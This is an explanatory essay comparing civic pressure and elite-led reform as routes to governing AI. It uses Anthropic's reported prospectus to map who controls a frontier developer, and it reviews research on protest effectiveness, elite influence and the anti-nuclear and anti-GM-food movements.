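# Civic pressure and elite-led reform in the governance of AI

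## Two routes to changing how a technology is governed

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and procedures that governments, international bodies and companies use to control how people develop and use AI systems. It includes statutes such as the European Union's AI Act and internal company policies on when a new model is safe enough to release. Much of the political dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

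The rules governing a technology can change by two routes. In one, organised citizens or workers press a company or a government from outside until it acts. In the other, an executive, an expert or an official starts the change from a position of authority. Both routes shaped the rules on nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops before they were used to change the rules on AI.

### What separates the routes

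Civil society means organised people outside government and company management, such as campaign groups, unions, residents' groups, charities, churches and professional bodies. Civic pressure is a nonviolent attempt by civil society to make a company or an official act differently. For example, opposition from environmental nonprofits, along with regulatory setbacks, complicated efforts to secure electricity for a data-centre campus planned for New Mexico, which is to provide computing power for OpenAI. Raimonde reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Oracle cited force majeure in September 2026, a claim that outside events prevent a party from fulfilling a contract.

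Elite-led reform is a change to rules or practice that starts with people who already hold office, expertise or corporate authority. One example is the Biden administration securing voluntary commitments from AI companies. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* lists this among the ways governments influence AI companies without formal legislation. No outside body could enforce the commitments, so they depended on the companies' consent and on what the companies thought the White House might do if they refused.

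The nonprofits in New Mexico had leverage but no authority over the project. Campaigners have leverage when they can withhold or endanger something their target needs, such as labour, permits, votes, customers or reputation. Officials and executives often don't need leverage because they already control all or part of the decision.

The political scientists Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish epistemic authority (others trust an actor's judgement of the evidence), market authority and moral authority, which comes from a mission widely regarded as good. AI companies have epistemic and market authority, while civil society groups rely mostly on moral authority. Erman and Furendal argue that a company in a regulatory process represents only itself, since no public has authorised it to decide for anyone else. By that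 test most campaign groups lack a mandate too, unless states delegate one, as they did to the Red Cross under the Geneva Conventions. A mandate matters because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must therefore be able to contest how companies settle the question.

### Who decides, and what they need

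No single body controls a frontier developer. Each body in the table makes decisions that affect what the developer can do, and each is open to pressure because it depends on others.

| Who decides | Over what | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Management and board | Training, release, safety policy | Skilled staff, capital, computing power, customers |
| Investors | Capital, some board seats | Returns, buyers for their shares |
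| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power, sales channels | Large customers, sites, electricity |
| Legislatures | Statutes, budgets, tax breaks | Votes, campaign money, expert advice |
| Regulators | Detailed rules, investigations, fines | A legal mandate, expertise, political backing |
| Courts | Liability, injunctions, the validity of rules | Claimants who bring cases, officials who carry out judgments |
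| Local permitting bodies | Land use, sometimes water and power | Voters' consent, tax revenue |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus shows who controls the company. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' voting power extends to the remaining directors and to most shareholder proposals. A campaign that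 wins over Anthropic's ordinary shareholders therefore gains very little influence over the company.

Staff are a better prospect. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 and its revenue at more than $6.6 million per employee over the preceding year. Losing even a modest number of employees would affect a company that earns so much with so few people, particularly if those who left were hard to replace.

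Investors can influence an AI company by raising concerns with management, voting on shareholder resolutions, replacing the board, selling their shares or suing, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Founder control weakens the options that depend on votes. Meta resisted shareholder activists on child safety for years before it agreed, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This does not prove that the activists brought about the settlement.

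Suppliers appear to have more power over Anthropic, but they also have strong reasons to keep it growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips. About 48% of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of partners that also sell competing models. However, Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A campaigner who asks a cloud company to cut Anthropic off is asking it to give up one of its largest customers and damage its own investment. Many of Anthropic's bills are also fixed while its revenue depends on use, so a voluntary pause, or anything else that delays a product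 or drives customers away, would quickly hurt its finances.

Legislators need both votes and information. In August 2026 the Republican party's Senate campaign committee warned in a private memo that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat over his record on data centres, and that politicians elsewhere would then avoid such projects, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in government, business, academia and civil society. One, a senator, said he could not grasp the nuances of so many issues without interest groups. He asks each group who disagrees with it, and discounts its view if he later finds a major objection that it left out. Most respondents said outsiders could reach them, but few dealt regularly with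 interest groups beyond their own institution. The 12 respondents, all in North America and Europe, cannot represent decision-makers generally, and the study's claims about how power works are hypotheses for others to test.

Regulators also need expertise, and the industry has most of it. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that states depend on private actors at every stage of AI policy because public bodies struggle to attract the talent they need, and that governments short of economic growth find it hard to refuse companies that promise it. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Even a strong statute leaves room for capture. Charbel, in *the invisible side of ai governance*, expects the success of the EU's AI Act to depend on the work of the AI Office, the European Commission body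 that oversees general-purpose models, and on the Commission's willingness to issue fines during a geopolitical crisis. Charbel co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which lobbies such officials.

Courts cannot act until someone brings a case, but the threat of a lawsuit still puts pressure on companies, especially because insurance may not cover the damage. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would then have to pay whatever part of an award its insurance did not cover.

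Local bodies hold what political scientists call a veto point, a stage at which one body can stop a decision. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a ballot measure in Grove City, Ohio, that requires approval for any development using more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The veto covers only one site, however, and an analyst quoted in the article expected developers to move blocked projects elsewhere, which would take extra time and money. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that Anthropic is expanding its data-centre network abroad to depend less on the United States. A local refusal is therefore more likely to delay a frontier developer than to stop it, unless many places refuse together.

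### From actor to enforcement

Any successful campaign has five links: actor, target, leverage, decision and enforcement. When a residents' group opposes a data centre, for example, the group is the actor and the county council is its target. Its leverage is the threat to vote councillors out at the next election. The decision is a vote against rezoning the land, and enforcement falls to the inspectors and courts that stop anyone who builds without permission. The residents want to change the developer's conduct, but they press the council because councillors, unlike the developer, need their votes.

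A campaign can fail at any link. Civil society groups often lack the funds, expertise and time to take part in AI governance, and officials may invite them only for show, as Renaissance Numérique (2025) warns. A petition from people who neither vote in a district nor buy the product has an actor and a target but little leverage. When a company makes a public pledge, there is a decision but no enforcement.

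Elite-led reform needs the same last two links, but in the third, access and trust replace leverage. Drawing on experience, Charbel describes how an adviser finds out what an official is working on that month, helps with it even if it is marginal to the adviser's own concerns, and waits until the official asks about something closer to them. He argues that in an executive branch where perhaps three or four people matter, arriving with urgent demands can permanently ruin the relationship. The method's weakness is that an official loses nothing by ignoring a helpful memo.

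### Three questions for every case

Would the change have happened anyway? Campaigners and reformers both tend to claim any welcome outcome that follows their work. A fairer measure is counterfactual influence, the probability of an outcome with the campaign minus its probability without it. Take an invented law that has a 50% chance of passing if a campaign runs and a 30% chance if it does not:

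0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

The campaign's influence is 20 percentage points. If 100 legislatures faced the same situation, about 50 would pass the law with a campaign and about 30 without one. If no campaign causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed, 30 of the 50 laws would have passed anyway. The chance that a campaign was decisive for any one of the 50 is then 20 in 50, or 40%. The campaign's influence is still 20 points if the bill fails, so a defeated campaign may have had as much influence as a successful one. Influence can also be negative. If the campaign angers undecided legislators and cuts the bill's chance of passing to 25%, its influence is minus 5 points.

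Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a campaign. They have to estimate it from similar places that had no campaign, from the timing of decisions, or from evidence of what officials planned beforehand. For most AI cases this evidence is thin, so any figure for a campaign's effect is a judgement.

A promise by one developer does not bind its rivals, which limits what the developer will promise. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals do not, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Statutes bind more companies but still have gaps. Charbel notes that the AI Act does not cover internal or military deployments.

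Changes to how a technology is governed may not last. A company can rewrite its own policy, and a higher level of government can override the laws of a lower one (pre-emption). Charbel concedes that access to the executive branch is fragile and most likely disappears on election day, while legislation and public pressure are slower but better able to survive a hostile government. Corporate structures can also expire. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days in the entity that holds Anthropic's controlling share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses.

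### Where the routes meet

Few campaigns use only one route. Scientists who sign a petition lend it the expertise that officials rely on. An open letter from employees to their chief executive counts as civic pressure because the employees, though they know the company from inside, are not its management. Campaign groups differ over how far to work within existing institutions. *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, which draws on interviews with five leading European digital rights groups, places them along a continuum from reform to revolution.

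CeSIA is a civil society organisation, and Charbel started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal. Yet he says that 70% of the centre's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. Through such work it helped add questions on whistleblower protection to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which AI companies report on their safety practices. A useful test for mixed cases is whether the target would have faced any consequences for refusing. If not, the reform depended on persuasion, whoever began it.

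Wealthy donors also fund civic pressure. *corporate campaigns work a key learning for ai safety* presents animal advocates' pressure campaigns against companies as a model, and notes that much of their funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donor co-founded Facebook. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so AI wealth may eventually fund a good deal of civil society.

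Credit is hard to assign when the two routes are mixed. Charbel attributed a series of AI governance outcomes to unseen work inside institutions, and a colleague objected that outside pressure may have created the conditions for that work. Charbel partly agreed, but added that "someone still had to walk through" the doors that press coverage had opened. They can both be right. For example, a hypothetical law might have a 30% chance of passing with a public campaign alone, an inside adviser alone, or neither, and a 50% chance with both. Removing either one would lower the chance by 20 points, so each made a 20-point difference, even though together they added only 20 points.

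## What has been measured about protest, public opinion and elite influence

Political scientists and economists have estimated the influence of protesters by comparing hundreds of uprisings, and by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with counties where it stayed dry. They have estimated the influence of elites by comparing the policies that rich Americans wanted with those that middle-income Americans wanted. None of these studies concerns AI, but they offer some of the best measurements of what protesters and elites can achieve. Activists have applied one finding, the "3.5% rule", well beyond the cases it was based on.

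### Campaigns to overthrow governments

In 2011 the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. All of them had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence for a territory, according to Commons Library, an online library for activists. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and about 26% of the violent ones met this standard.

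*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) found nearly the same result using a longer list of 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 565 had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society, than armed groups can. A large and varied movement has links to the soldiers, officials and business owners the government depends on, and some of them change sides. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

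The gap in success rates does not prove that nonviolence caused the successes. People might choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, and take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often after allowing for regime type, repression and military strength. This deals with the most obvious rival explanations, but some governments may have been weak in ways nobody recorded, for example because their leaders had already fallen out.

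Critics have also questioned the data. According to the *3.5% rule* entry of Kris Yotam's wiki, Alexei Anisin objected that Chenoweth and Stephan left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. Both omissions would make nonviolence look more effective than it was. He also said they overlooked unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which was pivotal in some revolutions. Chenoweth and a colleague have since widened the dataset and corrected errors. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that the numbers rest on accounts of very different movements, written at different times, in different languages and for different media, a problem that is harder to fix.

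Success rates have also fallen. Nonviolent campaigns won 65% of the time in the 1990s and more than 40% of the time in every decade from the 1960s until about 2010. The decline came as nonviolent campaigns became more common than ever, with 96 starting between 2010 and 2019. Chenoweth attributes it partly to governments learning to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but more to changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have also relied too heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and mass civil disobedience, which disrupt a government more and so give a movement more leverage.

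### The 3.5% rule

The 3.5% rule is the claim that no government has survived a campaign whose largest event drew at least 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth presented it in a 2013 talk, using the same dataset. The figure includes only people visible at that event, usually a mass demonstration, and leaves out everyone who supported the campaign in other ways. In the United States, 3.5% is about 11 million people, according to Politics Outdoors.

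Chenoweth (2024) has since qualified the rule heavily in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, writing that the figure describes a sample of past movements and does not predict the outcome of new ones. At least one movement, the uprising in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014, decisively failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most nonviolent movements that succeeded did so without reaching the 3.5% threshold.

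The rule is also easy to mistake for evidence that large crowds cause victory. A movement that can bring 3.5% of a country onto the streets usually already has good organisation, capable leaders and wide public sympathy, and those strengths may produce both the crowd and the victory. If so, an organisation that aims only for the crowd, perhaps by advertising one enormous march, would neglect the causes of success. Every campaign in the original data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and Chenoweth concedes that no one knows whether it will hold once people deliberately try to meet it.

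Campaigners still used the number for other purposes. The climate movement Extinction Rebellion based its strategy partly on it, a decision that *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* critiques sympathetically. Chenoweth has warned that the findings may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals.

The warning is well founded. A government facing a revolution falls when the people who carry out its orders stop doing so, and a crowd drawn from every part of society makes that more likely. A campaign for a regulation has to win a legislative majority or an agency decision, neither of which depends on anyone disobeying orders. Legislators can pass a bill on AI audits without any protests if enough of them find it sensible or useful, and they can ignore a very large march if the marchers live in the wrong districts or will vote the same way regardless.

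The two kinds of campaign also seek different outcomes. In principle, a dictator either leaves or stays, but a regulation can pass with a high threshold that exempts most companies, or with no budget for inspectors. Counting full successes within a year of a campaign's peak would not reveal these weaknesses. Most importantly, the dataset contains no campaigns for regulations, so it cannot be used to calculate their success rate at any level of turnout.

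### Rain and the Tea Party rallies

In a democracy, it is hard to measure how protests affect elections because a conservative district will probably have larger conservative rallies and also elect more conservative politicians, whether or not the rallies change anyone's mind. Researchers who compared districts with large and small rallies would therefore credit the protesters with votes that their side would have won anyway.

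Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative-libertarian movement in the United States that held its first large national protests on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. The organisers had fixed the date in advance, so they could not move the rallies to avoid rain.

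Because some counties are wetter than others, the researchers compared places with a similar historical chance of rain in April. Whether it rained on the day of the rallies was then close to random. To check this, they confirmed that rainy and dry counties had voted alike in earlier elections and that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the 2008 results. They then measured how much rain reduced attendance and compared what happened later in the two groups of counties. If the only relevant difference between the groups was the size of the rallies, any later gap in votes must come from the rallies.

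Rain cut attendance by about half. It lowered the share of a county's population at the rallies by 0.082 percentage points, from an average of 0.16%. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties that had stayed dry. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance gives the number of votes per protester:

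1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

Using unrounded figures, Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional protester produced 12.6 more Republican votes. They found almost no effect on the Democratic vote, which suggests that the rallies mobilized people who would otherwise not have voted.

One protester cannot persuade 12 people in an afternoon, so the researchers looked at what happened between the first rally and the election. Counties that were dry on the day of the first rally had about 13% more local organisers a year later. Their rallies in April 2010 were roughly twice as large, and their residents gave more money to a Tea Party political committee. In a survey shortly before the 2010 election, strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, compared with an average of 12%. The first rally seems to have mattered mainly because strangers met there and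 went on to organise together. Its effect did not fade as better information arrived, as it should have if politicians had merely treated the crowd as a sign of what voters already thought.

Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively, by the equivalent of about one extra vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, used to score them in 2010. Democrats from these districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

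The method depends on rain affecting votes only through attendance, and Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. Rain can make a rally miserable for those who come, so that fewer of them make friends or sign up, and it can discourage newspapers from covering the event. In either case the rallies would still have mattered, but the estimate of 12.6 votes per person would be wrong. The estimate also applies best to people whose attendance depends on the weather, who may be more moderate and more persuasive to their neighbours than committed activists.

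The results could also be due to chance. To test this, the researchers repeated their analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when no Tea Party rallies took place. Rainfall on 9.1% of those days produced an effect on Republican votes at least as large in either direction, which is weaker evidence than most economists like. The evidence is stronger when all the outcomes are combined, since only 2.9% of the other days gave a larger average effect. The researchers' estimate that the protests added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationally deserves more caution, because it applies the same number of added votes per protester to every rally in the country.

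Even with these doubts, the study comes closer than most to measuring counterfactual influence. It also undermines the 3.5% rule as a guide for democracies, because an average turnout of 0.16% was enough to shift votes. However, it cannot separate the influence of ordinary citizens from that of their better-funded allies. National organisations such as Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks supported the movement in rainy and dry counties alike, so comparing those counties cannot show how much the rallies depended on that support.

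### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Much of one major party already shared the Tea Party's goals. Black-led protests in the 1960s are a harder test of protest's influence, because black Americans were a minority facing discriminatory laws and a largely hostile majority. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied whether the tactics of black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 changed news coverage, speeches in Congress, public opinion and votes.

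In Wasow's theory, elites control most political communication, but activists can still push an issue onto the news agenda by staging events that journalists want to cover. Civil rights organisers often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, for voting rights protests partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery. Tactics also affect how journalists cover a protest. They tend to write about rights when police or vigilantes attack peaceful marchers, and about crime and order when protesters start the violence.

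Changes in public opinion fit the theory. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Concern about crime and disorder stayed in single digits until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached about 41% in August 1967. Neither change began with a presidential campaign, although both should have if candidates were leading opinion.

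To estimate the effect on elections, Wasow compared counties near protests with other counties, and each county with itself over time. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties close to nonviolent protests. For violent protests he used rain again, because it keeps rioters indoors as well as marchers. He studied the riots of April 1968 that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., and found that violent protests probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9% and tipped that year's presidential election to Richard Nixon.

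The upper end of that range is five times the lower end, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The conclusion about the election depends on both the rainfall estimate and a calculation of how several close states would have voted without the riots. Wasow also cites a study with a contrasting result, in which Enos, Kaufman and Sands found that rioting in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and produced a liberal shift on education ballot measures. Enos has cautioned against applying the 1968 results to the present. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes were different then and that the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest.

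These findings offer campaigners limited guidance on tactics. Wasow measured violence that protesters started, so his results are weak evidence about peaceful disruption such as blockades or sit-ins, and the nonviolent civil rights protests were often very disruptive. His results also don't settle how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones, known as the radical flank effect, which experiments test more directly. Chenoweth's research on revolutions is consistent with Wasow's on one point, that organised armed violence appears to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success. The effect of unarmed violence is less clear.

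### Whose preferences become policy

Winning over the public helps a campaign only if the public influences policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) concluded that average Americans have little or no independent influence on what their government does. Their article became one of the most widely quoted and most disputed in political science.

Earlier research had been more encouraging, showing that federal policy agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page pointed out that this could be a coincidence. If rich people or business lobbies get their way and the majority happens to agree with them, policy will match public opinion even though the public had no influence.

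To separate the groups, they assembled 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups were for and against the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years. They then ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each group's position is associated with the outcome while holding the others' positions constant.

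Taken alone, the views of average citizens had a coefficient of 0.64, which would suggest considerable influence. With all three groups in the same calculation the results were:

| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.56 |

The figure for average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Elite support made a large difference, as the government adopted about 18% of proposals that only one in five affluent people supported and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Even so, proposals with strong elite support failed more often than not. Any change to US policy has to pass many veto points, which favours people who are content with the existing rules.

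Gilens and Page also divided the interest groups into business groups and mass-based groups such as unions. They conclude in their summary that mass-based groups had little or no independent influence, but their estimates are more favourable. According to the article, as quoted by Econlib (2014), both coefficients were positive and highly significant, and the one for business was nearly twice as large (0.43 against 0.24). This may be the article's most useful result for civil society, since it suggests that organised citizens have some influence, although less than business, while unorganised opinion has almost none.

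Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and challenged the headline finding. Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a regression. Bashir argued that the method therefore tends to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their preferred outcome about as often as elites did. All three groups together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides whether a policy passes lies outside the model.

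Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the 1,779 questions and disagreed on 185. The rich got their way on 53% of those 185 questions and the middle on 47%, or about 98 to 87. If a coin toss had decided each one, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time.

*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argues that the rich and the middle can rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. For example, 70% of the rich and 55% of the middle might favour one policy, while 40% of the rich and 25% of the middle favour another. The rich are keener on both, but each group prefers the first. A government that listened only to the rich would still tend to give the middle the policies it liked best.

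These replies weaken the claim that the United States is an oligarchy, but they do not show that average citizens have power. If people usually get what they want because someone more influential wants it too, they are well served, but policy would not change if they changed their minds. The disagreement is partly over whether being well served or having influence matters. Agreement may be enough for someone judging whether a democracy delivers popular policies, but a campaigner needs to know whether changing the minds of middle-income voters would change the law, and 185 disputed questions are too few to answer that confidently.

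The affluent group in this research was also not very rich. Equality by Lot's *Gilens and Page* (2014) explains that "elite" in Gilens's earlier work meant the top tenth of earners. That group includes many doctors, lawyers and software engineers, whose opinions may be a poor guide to those of the few people who control a frontier developer.

### How far the findings reach a technical industry

The researchers measured the fall of governments, votes for candidates and changes in federal policy, but none measured effects on companies. A campaign that wants a frontier developer to delay a model can therefore draw on their work only if it plans to go through elections or legislation, and even then it must account for how likely officials are to enforce the law.

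The policy questions in Gilens and Page's data were also prominent enough for someone to pay for a survey on them. Sunlight Foundation's *American Oligarchy* (2014) describes them as high-salience issues. Many decisions about AI are not prominent. Few pollsters will ask the public which tests a developer must run before release, or how much computing power should make a model subject to a statute. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business usually beats ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and hard to see. If he was right, average results from prominent issues understate the advantage that AI companies have over the details of a rule. Campaigners would also have a reason to turn a technical question into a public one, as the protesters Wasow studied did with voting rights.

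The speed of AI development makes the comparison harder still. Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years, and the Tea Party's supporters waited 18 months for a national election. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a campaign could have the effect these studies describe and still produce a law written for systems that companies no longer sell.

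Tea Party supporters could also express their anger by voting Republican, and Democratic incumbents knew it. People worried about AI may be spread across both parties, or may care more about other issues when they vote. In either case, politicians would have less to fear from them, and an extra protester against AI could add far fewer than 12 votes.

Repeating the rainfall study for AI would be difficult because it needs hundreds of rallies on one day, with enough people at them for the weather to make a difference. A handful of marches outside company offices is not enough. Disputes over data centres are better suited to this kind of research because many local governments face similar proposals and only some face organised opposition. Researchers would still have to explain why opposition formed in some places and not in others, a problem the Tea Party study solved by using rainfall.

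## Conditions that let outsiders constrain an industry

Similar campaigns can have very different results. In the 1970s and early 1980s, opponents of nuclear power in many rich democracies marched, occupied construction sites and went to court. Some governments gave up their reactor plans, while others built most of the reactors they had intended. Researchers have looked for explanations in political systems, officials' motives and the structure of industries.

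### Nuclear power in four democracies

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He attributed their results to each country's political opportunity structure, meaning how open its political system is to outside demands and how able it is to carry them out. A system is more open if it has many parties, an independent legislature and officials who routinely consult interest groups. It is better able to carry out policy if power is centralised, the government controls the industry concerned and courts rarely intervene.

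| Country | Open to demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Opponents' main tactics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | Demonstrations, site occupations | The government built most of its programme |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics, a referendum | Parliament limited the programme |
| United States | Yes | No | Lobbying, hearings, lawsuits | Delays and rising costs |
| West Germany | No | No | Demonstrations, occupations, lawsuits | Delays and stalemate |

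Openness mainly affected tactics, because people whom parties and agencies listened to had less reason to occupy a building site. The state's capacity affected the outcome. The French government could ignore its opponents and keep building, while the Swedish government could adopt some of their demands and carry them out. In the United States and West Germany, courts, licensing bodies and state governments could delay reactors that national leaders wanted. Opponents there could succeed without persuading those leaders if they made plants so slow and expensive to build that electricity companies lost interest.

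A weak state makes it easier for campaigners to stop something but harder for them to get a new rule enforced. For example, divided authority could help campaigners against AI data centres, but it would also leave a law on model testing unenforced.

Kitschelt's four countries each had a different combination of openness and capacity, so any other difference between them might explain the results equally well. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb extended the comparison to 18 countries in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. He measured openness by six features, including federalism, judicial review and referendums, and added factors that earlier researchers had often left out. Institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among politicians and campaigners' goals.

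Outsiders can stop a programme before it starts more easily than they can close one down. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, opponents mobilised while governments were still planning their first nuclear reactors and had little past spending to defend. Austria was an exception. It completed a plant at Zwentendorf in 1978, but voters blocked its opening in a referendum the same year.

Opportunity structures can also change, sometimes because of the movements themselves. Europe's green parties, which Kolb describes as partly an offspring of the anti-nuclear movement, began joining governments in the mid-1990s. Germany, which Kitschelt had classed as closed, phased out nuclear power between 2011 and 2023. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests,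 spent only a few hours on each historical case, so these figures are rough judgements.

### Officials who gain by responding

Even in an open system, outsiders need someone in office to act. The sociologist Edwin Amenta and his colleagues developed the political mediation model from their research on the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement that demanded pensions of $200 a month for older Americans. In their model, campaigners mobilise, and an official who sees a chance to win votes or advance an existing aim uses their authority to change policy. If nobody in office stands to gain, even a large movement may achieve little.

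If protesters influenced policy directly, stronger movements would win more often everywhere, but if officials mediate their influence, strength should matter only where some officials are sympathetic or afraid of losing their seats. Kolb cites several studies in which a movement's strength had no effect on policy. That fits the mediation model, but it also fits the simpler view that protest rarely matters.

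The gain usually comes from elections. Kolb describes politicians as weighing their own preferences against the position most likely to get them re-elected. He argues that public opinion can affect policy only when elites disagree. If every major party supports a technology, its opponents have no major party to vote for.

Chernobyl was an unusually good test of how much this matters, because people across Western Europe learned of the same accident at the same time. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted the anti-nuclear protests that one national newspaper reported in each of four countries. Protests surged in West Germany, Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, and the French and Dutch movements drew almost no additional support.

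In the first weeks nobody could reliably say which areas were worst affected, so radiation levels do not explain the difference. But the Germans already had a campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. About 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the accident, and the Social Democrats, a major opposition party, had opposed the plant since 1984. In France the movement had been marginal since the Socialists took office in 1981, and all the major parties supported nuclear power. A sudden event that makes a risk visible, known as a trigger event, seems to draw people into a campaign only if one already exists. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* reaches the same conclusion about movements generally.

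With a national election approaching, the Dutch government responded to the accident by quickly postponing its decision on two new nuclear stations, before protesters could force it to. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. To claim the delay as a victory, campaigners would have to show that ministers feared organised opponents and not just worried voters.

### Brands, buyers and suppliers

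Outsiders can put pressure on companies through their customers rather than through elections. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman argued that researchers had paid too little attention to movement targets other than the state. She identified the structure of the food industry as a primary reason the movement against genetically modified crops succeeded in Western Europe. This approach is known as industry opportunity structure.

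Campaigners who cannot influence a producer can look for a company between the producer and the public, such as a supermarket, that has a valuable brand and little to gain from the disputed product. If a supermarket refuses an ingredient, its suppliers have to find a substitute or lose its business, and the ingredient's producer can lose a market without any change in the law.

The strategy does not work everywhere. In the late 1990s, British campaigners effectively closed their country's market to genetically modified food, while a similar American movement had a negligible impact. *Targeting capital* attributes the difference to how the two countries' food supply chains were organised and to the cultural setting in which companies did business.

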